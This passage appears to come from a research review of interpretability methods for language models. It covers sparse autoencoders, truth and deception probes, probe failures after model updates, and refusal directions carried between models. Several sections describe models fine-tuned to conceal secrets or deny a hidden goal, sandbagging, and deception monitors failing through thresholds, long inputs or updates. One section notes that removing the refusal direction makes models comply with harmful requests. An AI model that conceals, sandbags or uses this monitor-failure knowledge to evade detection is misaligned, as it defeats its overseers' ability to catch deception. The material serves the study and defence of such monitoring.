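Part of the loss came from the SAE itself, which discarded information that mattered mainly on new data. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, so that the probes could use every feature at once. On familiar data, the AUC of these probes was only 0.002 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations, but on the new data it was 0.048 lower.

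The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the team had used the SAE to clean the probe's training data. They had found, using an SAE feature that responded to question marks, that only the harmless set contained questions. Without the cleaning, the probe might have learned to detect questions. Smith and colleagues also point out that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do badly. After these and similar results, they made basic SAE research a lower priority, but still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

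### Withheld combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that such results count against the way SAEs learn their features, not against sparse decomposition itself. They assume that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. If z lists the strengths of the concepts, the activation is y = Wz, where each column of W is one concept's direction. Many different lists z give the same y, so recovering the right one requires an extra assumption, usually that only a few concepts are active at once.

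An SAE estimates the list with a single pass through its encoder. The alternative is to solve a new problem for every activation:

minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in h)

A solver called FISTA starts with h = 0 and improves it step by step. Given the right W, its result doesn't depend on which concepts occurred together in earlier data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations, so they knew the true W, and withheld some combinations of concepts from training. The smallest case has three concepts, two of them active at a time. The training data contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the test data contain the pair (1, 3). The task is to predict whether concept 1 is strongly active. Because concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in training, a classifier can do well there by relying partly on which other concepts are active, but this shortcut fails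 on the test pair.

With the true dictionary, the solver's output gave an accuracy of about 0.97 on withheld combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the task was solvable. SAE features had no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations, even with more training data.

To find out which part of the SAE caused the problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept its learned dictionary and replaced its encoder with the solver, but performance barely improved. They then compared the dictionary with the true one and found that many of its directions were substantially wrong, so no encoder could have recovered the right concepts from it. An older method, which alternates between solving for h and adjusting W, learned better dictionaries when there were few concepts. With up to 500 concepts, it gave an accuracy of 0.92 on withheld combinations, compared with 0.83 for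 the linear probe, but by 5,000 concepts it was failing too.

This explanation fits the results on real text, but nobody has confirmed it there. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for an SAE. Those tests used familiar data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts.

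Their theory also suggests that linear probes should perform poorly. If 100 concepts out of a million are active, the solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear method needs about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. A typical model has around 4,096. Yet a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, so detecting one useful property evidently doesn't require recovering every concept.

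### From base models to chat models

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to keep using one after developers turn a base model into a chat model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral 7B and another on the chat version, then applied both SAEs to both models. To test each combination, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the loss, or error in predicting the next token.

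| SAE trained on | Applied to | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1.51 | 1.63 | 68% |
| Chat | Base | 1.51 | 1.79 | 53% |
| Chat | Chat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Base | Chat | 1.70 | 1.80 | 61% |

On the chat model, the base SAE preserved predictions almost as well as the chat SAE but explained less of the variance. The chat SAE transferred less well to the base model. The table leaves out unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at special tokens and line breaks. When Kissane and colleagues included these, the base SAE explained only 32% of the variance in the chat model. Training it on another 5 million tokens raised this to 65%, whereas training an SAE from scratch had taken 800 million. Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights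 more than usual.

These tests used ordinary text. On the chat model's own answers to instructions, the base SAE raised the model's loss from 0.16 to 0.49, and the chat SAE raised it to 0.46. Both SAEs had learned from ordinary text, and changing the text increased the loss much more than changing the model did.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the result to a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. An SAE trained on the base model worked about as well as one trained on the instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer.

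Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features keep their meaning. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. The sets of active features in the two models had a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5, so the same token often activated different features of the same SAE. Some of this mismatch would probably occur between any two activations that differ so much.

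Their study of refusals is stronger evidence that the use of features changes after chat training. In Gemma 2 2B, they selected the 64 features whose activity increased most on harmful requests, separately for the base model and the chat model. Only five features were in both sets. Removing a direction built from the chat model's set reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's set reduced it only to about 70%. A label based on a feature's activity in the base model may therefore miss what the feature does after chat training, even though the SAE still reconstructs the activations well.

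SAEs can also be transferred between models of different sizes if their weights are converted. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a matrix and an offset to map one model's residual stream to another's, then used them to convert the SAE weights. They propose training SAEs on small models first to save computation on large ones.

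### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a collection of automated tests, to compare SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of these tests by repeating each one on the same SAE with different seeds, tracking the scores while SAEs were training, and, where possible, comparing the scores with true quality on artificial data with known features.

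Two evaluations failed badly as measures of SAE quality. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the features for one class damages only that class's probe. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 to distinguish them reliably from a single run of each. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting features can correct a biased classifier, such as one that has learned to associate doctors with men. With 500 features removed, scores on both evaluations fell as training progressed, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

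These failures weaken some of the evidence that SAEs need little data. Ghosh and colleagues found that targeted probe perturbation hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million activations, but a measure this unreliable could easily miss a real difference. Their results for reconstruction are more trustworthy. They also found that training on unusually varied activations improved label scores in 79% of comparisons while making reconstruction worse, so a higher label score doesn't necessarily mean a better SAE. Korznikov and colleagues had already shown that SAEs with random parts can score well on labels.

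The most reliable evaluation in Chanin's audit was based on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. With five-feature classifiers, it could distinguish two SAEs whose accuracy differed by only 0.008, so the negative result that Kantamneni and colleagues reported is unlikely to be just measurement noise.

Even this evaluation did not reliably distinguish SAEs of similar design. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27 scores, a different variant scored best for each seed.

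## Probes on new topics and on models that keep training

Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect harmful requests, and it remained almost perfect on new jailbreaks. But other linear probes fail when the word "not" is added to a sentence, or when developers train the model a little longer.

### How training chooses a direction

Researchers usually fit linear probes by logistic regression, which turns the score s = w · x + b into a probability:

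p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With y = 1 for a positive example and y = 0 for a negative one, training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Confident mistakes cost the most. Each training step adds to w a small multiple of the average, over all examples, of

(y − p) x

Positive examples therefore move w towards their activations and negative examples move it away from theirs, while examples the probe already gets right have little effect. If w and b start at zero, p is 0.5 for every example, and the first training step on balanced data moves w in the direction from the average negative activation to the average positive one.

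The labels enter this calculation only as ones and zeros, so w can pick up any difference between the two groups, just as a sentiment probe can learn to tell comedies from horror films. A truth probe might pick up topic, sentence format or how likely the text is. "Paris is in France", for example, is true, but it is also more probable than "Paris is in Japan". High accuracy on similar statements doesn't show which of these the probe has picked up, and neither do control tasks, which detect only memorising.

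### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, then used them to classify true and false statements. The probes did well on Spanish-to-English translations, where truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the more probable statements tended to be false. Marks and Tegmark concluded that language models represent something about truth beyond plausibility. They also found that truth probes generalised better in larger models, and when the training data included statements together with their opposites.

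Opposites matter because probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann reported. A probe that had learned word association would fail in this way. "Paris" and "France" go together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. Among negated statements, the ones with associated words are false, so the probe would rank false statements above true ones.

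*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found such a reversal at certain depths. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on similar facts. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on the negated versions was close to 0, where guessing would give 0.5. An AUC of 0 requires as much information as an AUC of 1, so these probes were using a real signal, but its relation to truth depended on the word "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Comparing layers on affirmative statements alone would have given no reason to prefer the middle ones.

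*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes that probes generally fail on negated statements, and proposes that whether they fail depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Marks and Tegmark saw an improvement in larger models, which fits that view.

A new task is harder for a probe than an added "not". In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, beat two simpler methods by nearly 20 percentage points on held-out questions from the test but failed on eight other datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that truth probes generally fail to transfer between tasks. Its sparse probes, which could use only a few components of the activation, relied on almost entirely different components for different tasks. This is weaker evidence than the failure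 to transfer, because when several components carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and two probes may use different ones.

### Deception probes and their thresholds

Researchers usually run truth probes on statements they supply, but a deception probe has to identify which of the model's own replies contradict what the model otherwise treats as true.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built a deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), and several later studies have retested it. They placed the same facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and trained the probe to distinguish the two cases from activations on the facts. Because the facts were the same in both cases, the probe couldn't infer the label from their wording, though it could still infer it from the instruction. A second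 training set used role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. To score a reply, they averaged the probe's output over its tokens.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite an AUC above 0.998 for a probe distinguishing one model's deceptive responses from control responses. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of the control responses, the probe missed only 4% of the deceptive ones on one dataset.

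In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the control responses, although the probe judges each response by its average score. When they set the threshold using these averages instead, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must have been higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of control responses.

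AUC would not have revealed the problem, because it depends only on how the probe ranks responses. Suppose every deceptive response scores higher than 97.9% of the honest ones and lower than the rest. The AUC is then 0.979, but a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses catches no deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents also had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

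### Lies of a different kind

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe for each of 31 models and tested it on new lies. They used 64 prompts that encouraged lying, for example through pressure or role-play, and 64 that encouraged honesty. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies) was 0.84.

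They then fine-tuned 13 models to conceal something. One type denied knowing the user's gender but used the feminine form "allée" when translating into French. On the fine-tuned models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on prompted lies in the corresponding original models. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure came from the threshold.

Changes in the models' weights don't explain this drop, because each fine-tuned model had its own newly trained probe. To test whether fine-tuning or the type of lie was responsible, Cooney and colleagues gave an original model the gender secret in a prompt. The probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.5, so the new type of lie was enough to make it fail. Another probe, trained on the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but had a median of 0.65 on the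 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning does seem to have lowered that probe's scores.

On an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, lie detectors also performed close to chance in many settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes how that benchmark's test sets differ in what the lies are about, such as whether the model is human or what it knows about biosecurity, and in why the model lies. Faulty labels may explain some of the failures. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers in one multiple-choice set, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

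### Obedience mistaken for honesty

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for the properties that lie-detection probes detect instead of truth. They had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested could separate the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. But the two groups of answers followed different system prompts, the instructions at the start of a conversation, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both groups of answers placed after the character's prompt.

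Other tests used cases where a suspected shortcut and the truth favour different answers. In the likelihood test, the model saw examples in which wrong answers earned a reward, until it assigned a false answer a higher probability than the true one. In the compliance test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and the options were "(13)" and "[11]", so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

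| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

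The first four probes all scored below chance on compliance, which means they tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one. One possible reason is that the first probe's training data put true facts after an instruction to be dishonest, so the "dishonest" examples were also the disobedient ones.

Von Klinski's group designed the last probe in the table to avoid these shortcuts. Its training data included questions whose right answer was disobedient and unlikely, so its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the likelihood and compliance tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same prompt.

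The character test also assumes that a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that accurately tracked the flat-earther's beliefs would fail the test.

### Repairs through selection and more varied data

When a probe transfers poorly, part of it can still be useful. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill's role-playing set in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Restricting the probe to selected components of the activations raised its AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

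Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI changed the training data instead. For *Telling FIBS*, they assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false, and in most cases that statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They then tested probes on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them did have it. The visible transcripts were alike, but the most flexible probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. It was a small transformer that read six layers and many tokens, rather than a linear probe.

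This contrasts with Cooney and colleagues' poor results on concealed behaviour, but both the data and the probe had changed. Hollinsworth's group varied the amount of data separately and found that more data improved detection of sabotage by AI agents. More varied data doesn't always help a simple probe, though. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

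### A short request in a long input

A probe can also fail because of how it combines scores from different tokens, even if its direction still works on each one. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested them on prompts that hid such a request among whole repositories of code. The simplest probe averages over all n tokens:

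score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 10, while every other token in the prompt scores −1. By itself, the request averages 10. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code.

| Probe | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
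| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. But the weights have to add up to one, and hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can still take most of the total. The repaired design calculates a weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. Adding harmless text can't dilute that maximum. (The short and long tests used different requests, so the lower miss rate on long prompts doesn't mean that those are easier.)

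Taking a maximum can raise the false-alarm rate, because a longer harmless prompt offers more chances for something to score high. The rate stayed low in this design, but another probe based on maximums flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

### Information that outlasts the probe

Updating the target model can break a probe even if the inputs stay the same. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to small language models and then kept training the models. Within 1,500 further steps, the probes had fallen to near chance for all three random seeds. Dingeto repaired them without any labels:

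1. Run the same text through the old and new versions of the model, and save each pair of activations, x from the old version and x′ from the new one.
2. Find the matrix A and offset c that make Ax′ + c as close as possible to x on average. This is an affine map.
3. Apply the old probe to Ax′ + c.

With about 7,000 pairs, the map restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. The repaired score is

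w · (Ax′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · x′ + (w · c + b)

This is a linear probe on the new activations with different weights, so the updated model must still have encoded the property linearly, in a direction that the old probe weights didn't capture.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the probe has w = (1, 0) because the first number carries the property. Further training might move the property to the second number, since training rewards the model for predicting text well, whether or not information stays in the same place. The model's later layers change at the same time to use the property there, so the model performs as well as before, but the frozen probe still uses the first number. Rotating the activations would fix the probe in this example. In Dingeto's experiments, rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing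 the space along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

Sometimes further training does remove some of the information. Dingeto trained one small model with an extra objective that kept certain words easy to read from its activations. After 2,000 steps of training without that objective, even new probes had an AUC of only about 0.8 for those words, down from 0.98 or more. Realignment can't fix this, because a realigned probe is still a linear probe on the new activations and can't find anything a newly trained one would miss.

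Dingeto cites similar results in larger models from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan froze four kinds of safety probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, reduced the AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%. Probes for personal information were affected most often, with a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe.

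These losses were smaller than those Dingeto found, perhaps because LoRA changes a model less than continued training of all its weights. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or got above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. However, the best realigned probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original AUC of 0.855. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

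### Thresholds after an update

A probe can pass Duan's test and still become unusable. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim measured this in 18 comparisons between successive versions of public models. Before each update, they set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After the update, the false-alarm rate had at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18 probes.

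Realignment preserved the AUC in their tests but didn't reliably restore the false-alarm rate. With one standard way of fitting the map, the rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold this way requires no new labels, but checking how many harmful prompts the probe now misses still requires known harmful examples.

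Neither repair corrects a probe that was reading the wrong property from the start. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones restores the probe's old score, but also its reliance on shortcuts. For example, a lie detector that tracked obedience before an update will still track it afterwards.

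## Refusal, correctness and sentiment directions carried from one model to another

Dingeto repaired a probe by fitting a linear map between two versions of one model. Armstrong and colleagues used the same idea to transfer interpretability tools between models trained by different companies. They took three tools from a source model (a direction that controls refusal, a direction that identifies correct answers, and a sentiment probe) and applied them in a target model. The transferred tools worked about as well as the target's own, but only when the prompts used to fit the map resembled the text the tools operate on.

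### Fitting the map

The refusal direction is a difference of means, like the sentiment probe. Armstrong and colleagues calculated it from activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded at the last token and usually about halfway through the layers:

δ = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

Adding a multiple of δ to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing δ makes it comply with harmful ones.

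The correctness direction is an average over 50 questions with known answers. Each question contributes the activation for its right answer minus the average activation for its wrong answers. The predicted answer to a new question is the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction. This can be much more accurate than picking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In Qwen2.5 72B, it raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 58% to 93%.

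To carry a direction, they paired the two models' activations for the same unlabelled prompts, x from the source and y from the target, and fitted a matrix W and an offset b by ridge regression. This method minimises

sum over prompts of ‖y − (xW + b)‖² + λ × (sum of the squared entries of W)

The penalty λ discourages large entries, which limits overfitting. Armstrong and colleagues chose λ by leaving out each prompt in turn, fitting a map on the rest, and measuring how well that map predicted the omitted prompt.

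If both averages go through the map, the offset cancels:

(x̄_harmful W + b) − (x̄_harmless W + b) = δW

The carried direction is therefore δW, apart from some rescaling. Calculating it requires labels for the source's prompts but none for the target's.

### The recovery score

Armstrong and colleagues compared each carried tool with the target's own ("native") tool:

R = (carried effect − no effect) / (native effect − no effect)

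"No effect" here means the result without any tool. Suppose a model normally refuses 2% of harmless requests, its own refusal direction raises this to 82%, and a direction carried over from another model raises it to 42%. Then R = (42 − 2)/(82 − 2) = 50%. R is negative if the carried tool does worse than using no tool.

The 11 models come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and form 110 ordered pairs of source and target. The main experiments used five seeds, which changed the prompts used for the tools and the maps. The results exclude targets whose own tool didn't work, since there was no effect to recover. For example, Mistral 7B refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with, so the refusal results leave it out as a target and cover 100 pairs.

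The table gives recovery for refusal and for the two question sets, and plain accuracy for sentiment, where the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%.

| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
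| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The ordinary questions were 5,400 prompts from nine domains, including GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The task prompts were unlabelled text of the kind each tool operates on: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, the answer options for 200 questions from each question set, or 256 film reviews.

For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the ordinary questions was enough for an average recovery of 102%, although the worst of 500 runs recovered only 44%. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues carried a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3.1 70B and asked Llama for three jobs related to computer programming. Llama listed the jobs as usual when the map was fitted only on ordinary questions, but with task prompts added it refused, in the same words as when they used Llama's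 own direction.

The effect was specific to the carried direction. Random directions of the same length, and random source directions passed through the map, recovered at most 1% of refusal steering. Directions at right angles to the target model's own direction were a further control.

The 102% recovery is for one steering strength per target, and the figure over the whole range of strengths was 95%, so it doesn't show that carried directions are better than native ones. It is also less surprising than it sounds, because the target's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A map that fits both kinds of prompt well will turn the source's difference into the target's almost automatically, even if the two models have little else in common. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence of a shared representation, because nobody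 selected those questions to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Removing refusal was harder than inducing it. When Armstrong and colleagues removed a single direction from every layer, task prompts raised recovery only from 71% to 82%, possibly because a direction estimated at one layer does not suit the others. When they transferred a separate direction for each layer, recovery reached 101% of what the target model's own layer-by-layer directions achieved.

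### Deriving the coverage score

Why should the map's data matter so much? Armstrong and colleagues start by assuming that the two models correspond linearly, so that

y = xA + b + noise

for some fixed matrix A. On average, the target's own direction is then δA. Ridge regression can estimate A only where the source activations vary. Along each main axis of the training data, let s be the total squared deviation of the prompts from their average. The penalty shrinks the part of δ that lies along that axis by the factor

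s / (s + λ)

This is close to 1 if the data vary a lot along the axis and 0 if they don't vary at all. Call the shrunken direction the covered part of δ. On average, the map carries the covered part instead of δ itself, and the coverage score is

c = (length of the covered part) / (length of δ)

Take a direction (3, 4), with s = 99 along the first axis, s = 1 along the second, and a penalty of 1.

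1. The shrinking factors are 99/100 and 1/2.
2. The covered part is (2.97, 2), with a length of about 3.58.
3. The full direction has a length of 5, so c ≈ 0.72.

If A leaves directions unchanged, the carried direction is about 19 degrees off. Adding prompts that vary along the second axis, until s = 99 there too, would change the covered part to (2.97, 3.96), which points in exactly the right direction, and would raise c to 0.99.

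In general, the angle θ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and grows if A shrinks this direction much more than others. In the example κ = 1, so the bound is about 44 degrees, well above the actual error.

### What counts as covered

The map fitted on the ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the ARC gain, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction comes from comparing activations for right and wrong answers to the same question, but these 600 questions came without answers. They therefore supplied plenty of variation between science topics but little between right and wrong answers. A dataset on the right subject can still lack the variation needed to map a direction.

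This explanation doesn't account for the 77% recovery on TruthfulQA, whose questions also came without answers. The average coverage scores were similar, at 0.58 for ARC and 0.64 for TruthfulQA. Part of the gap in recovery comes from how R is calculated. Before any direction was applied, the targets averaged about 57% accuracy on ARC and 38% on TruthfulQA, and their own directions raised this to about 79% and 76%. A carried direction that gave 60% accuracy would therefore recover about 14% of the gain on ARC but 58% on TruthfulQA.

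Coverage and recovery tended to rise together across all pairs, maps and seeds. Their rank correlation was about 0.7 for refusal and for both question sets, but only 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. This pattern mostly reflects differences between the maps' training sets. Among pairs whose maps were trained only on the ordinary questions, coverage had almost no correlation with refusal recovery (−0.05), so it can't be used to pick the best source model.

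To choose a source model, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target model's activations with ones mapped from each source and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that caused the smallest change raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. The best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

Tools with similar coverage scores can also differ widely in how much they recover. Refusal had an average coverage of 0.88 with ordinary questions and recovered 54%, while ARC had 0.83 with task prompts and recovered 88%. Someone with a new tool can use the score to compare training sets, but not to predict how much the tool will recover.

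An independent experiment partly supports the coverage account. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on neutral Wikipedia text. Truthfulness and sentiment directions carried across by these maps kept 44% to 93% of the native steering effect, roughly what one might expect from maps fitted without task prompts. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text.

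Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes as Dingeto did, by mapping the target model's activations back into the source model's space. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was more than the steering directions kept, partly because AUC changes little near its maximum. The best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness and sentiment tools only for reading, so their results don't show that those directions would steer a target model equally well.

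### Earlier failures

Earlier reports differed on whether linear maps generalise. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) reported that one linear map could carry steering directions for several concepts. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that maps failed completely when moved from one kind of question to another.

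The second of these papers used R² to measure how well a map predicts activations. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average activation in the test data. Averaged over 20 pairs of models, maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an R² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K. Maps fitted on GSM8K had an R² of 0.26 on GSM8K and −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The paper concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy "geometrically orthogonal latent subspaces".

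The later experiments by Armstrong's group point to a simpler explanation, that the earlier maps failed because they had to extrapolate. A single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47, almost the same as the 0.48 for maps fitted separately to each domain. One map could not have done so well on all of them if the domains required incompatible maps. Fitting on more varied domains doesn't remove the extrapolation problem, since maps fitted on eight domains still averaged −0.62 on the ninth.

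A carried direction can still work when the map's R² is negative. The map can shift every activation in a new domain by the same amount, which makes its predictions inaccurate, but the shift cancels when researchers subtract one average from another.

Coverage explains the results of *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) less completely. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, and the models then often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a direction from the difference between average activations before and after fine-tuning, and subtracting that direction reduced this behaviour.

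Syed then used ridge regression to carry the directions between models. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the behaviour substantially. For instance, the one carried from Qwen to Llama cut the number of affected answers from 79 to 33 out of 115. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction.

Poor coverage could make a carried direction little better than a random one, but it can't explain why Syed's random directions worked at all, since those in Armstrong's experiments had almost no effect. Syed's controls suggest that length was the reason. In Llama, a random direction with the same length as the native one changed at most two answers. In the cross-model test, the random direction was matched to the carried direction, which had a different length. A random direction contains no information about the source model, so, apart from chance,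 only this difference in length can explain its larger effect. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every direction the same length in a given target.

Syed also used a penalty of 1 for every pair, although activations in different model families can have very different scales. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. The same penalty could leave a direction well covered in one source model and poorly covered in another. Nobody has calculated coverage for Syed's maps, so this is a guess.

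### Small models, non-linear maps and the choice of layer

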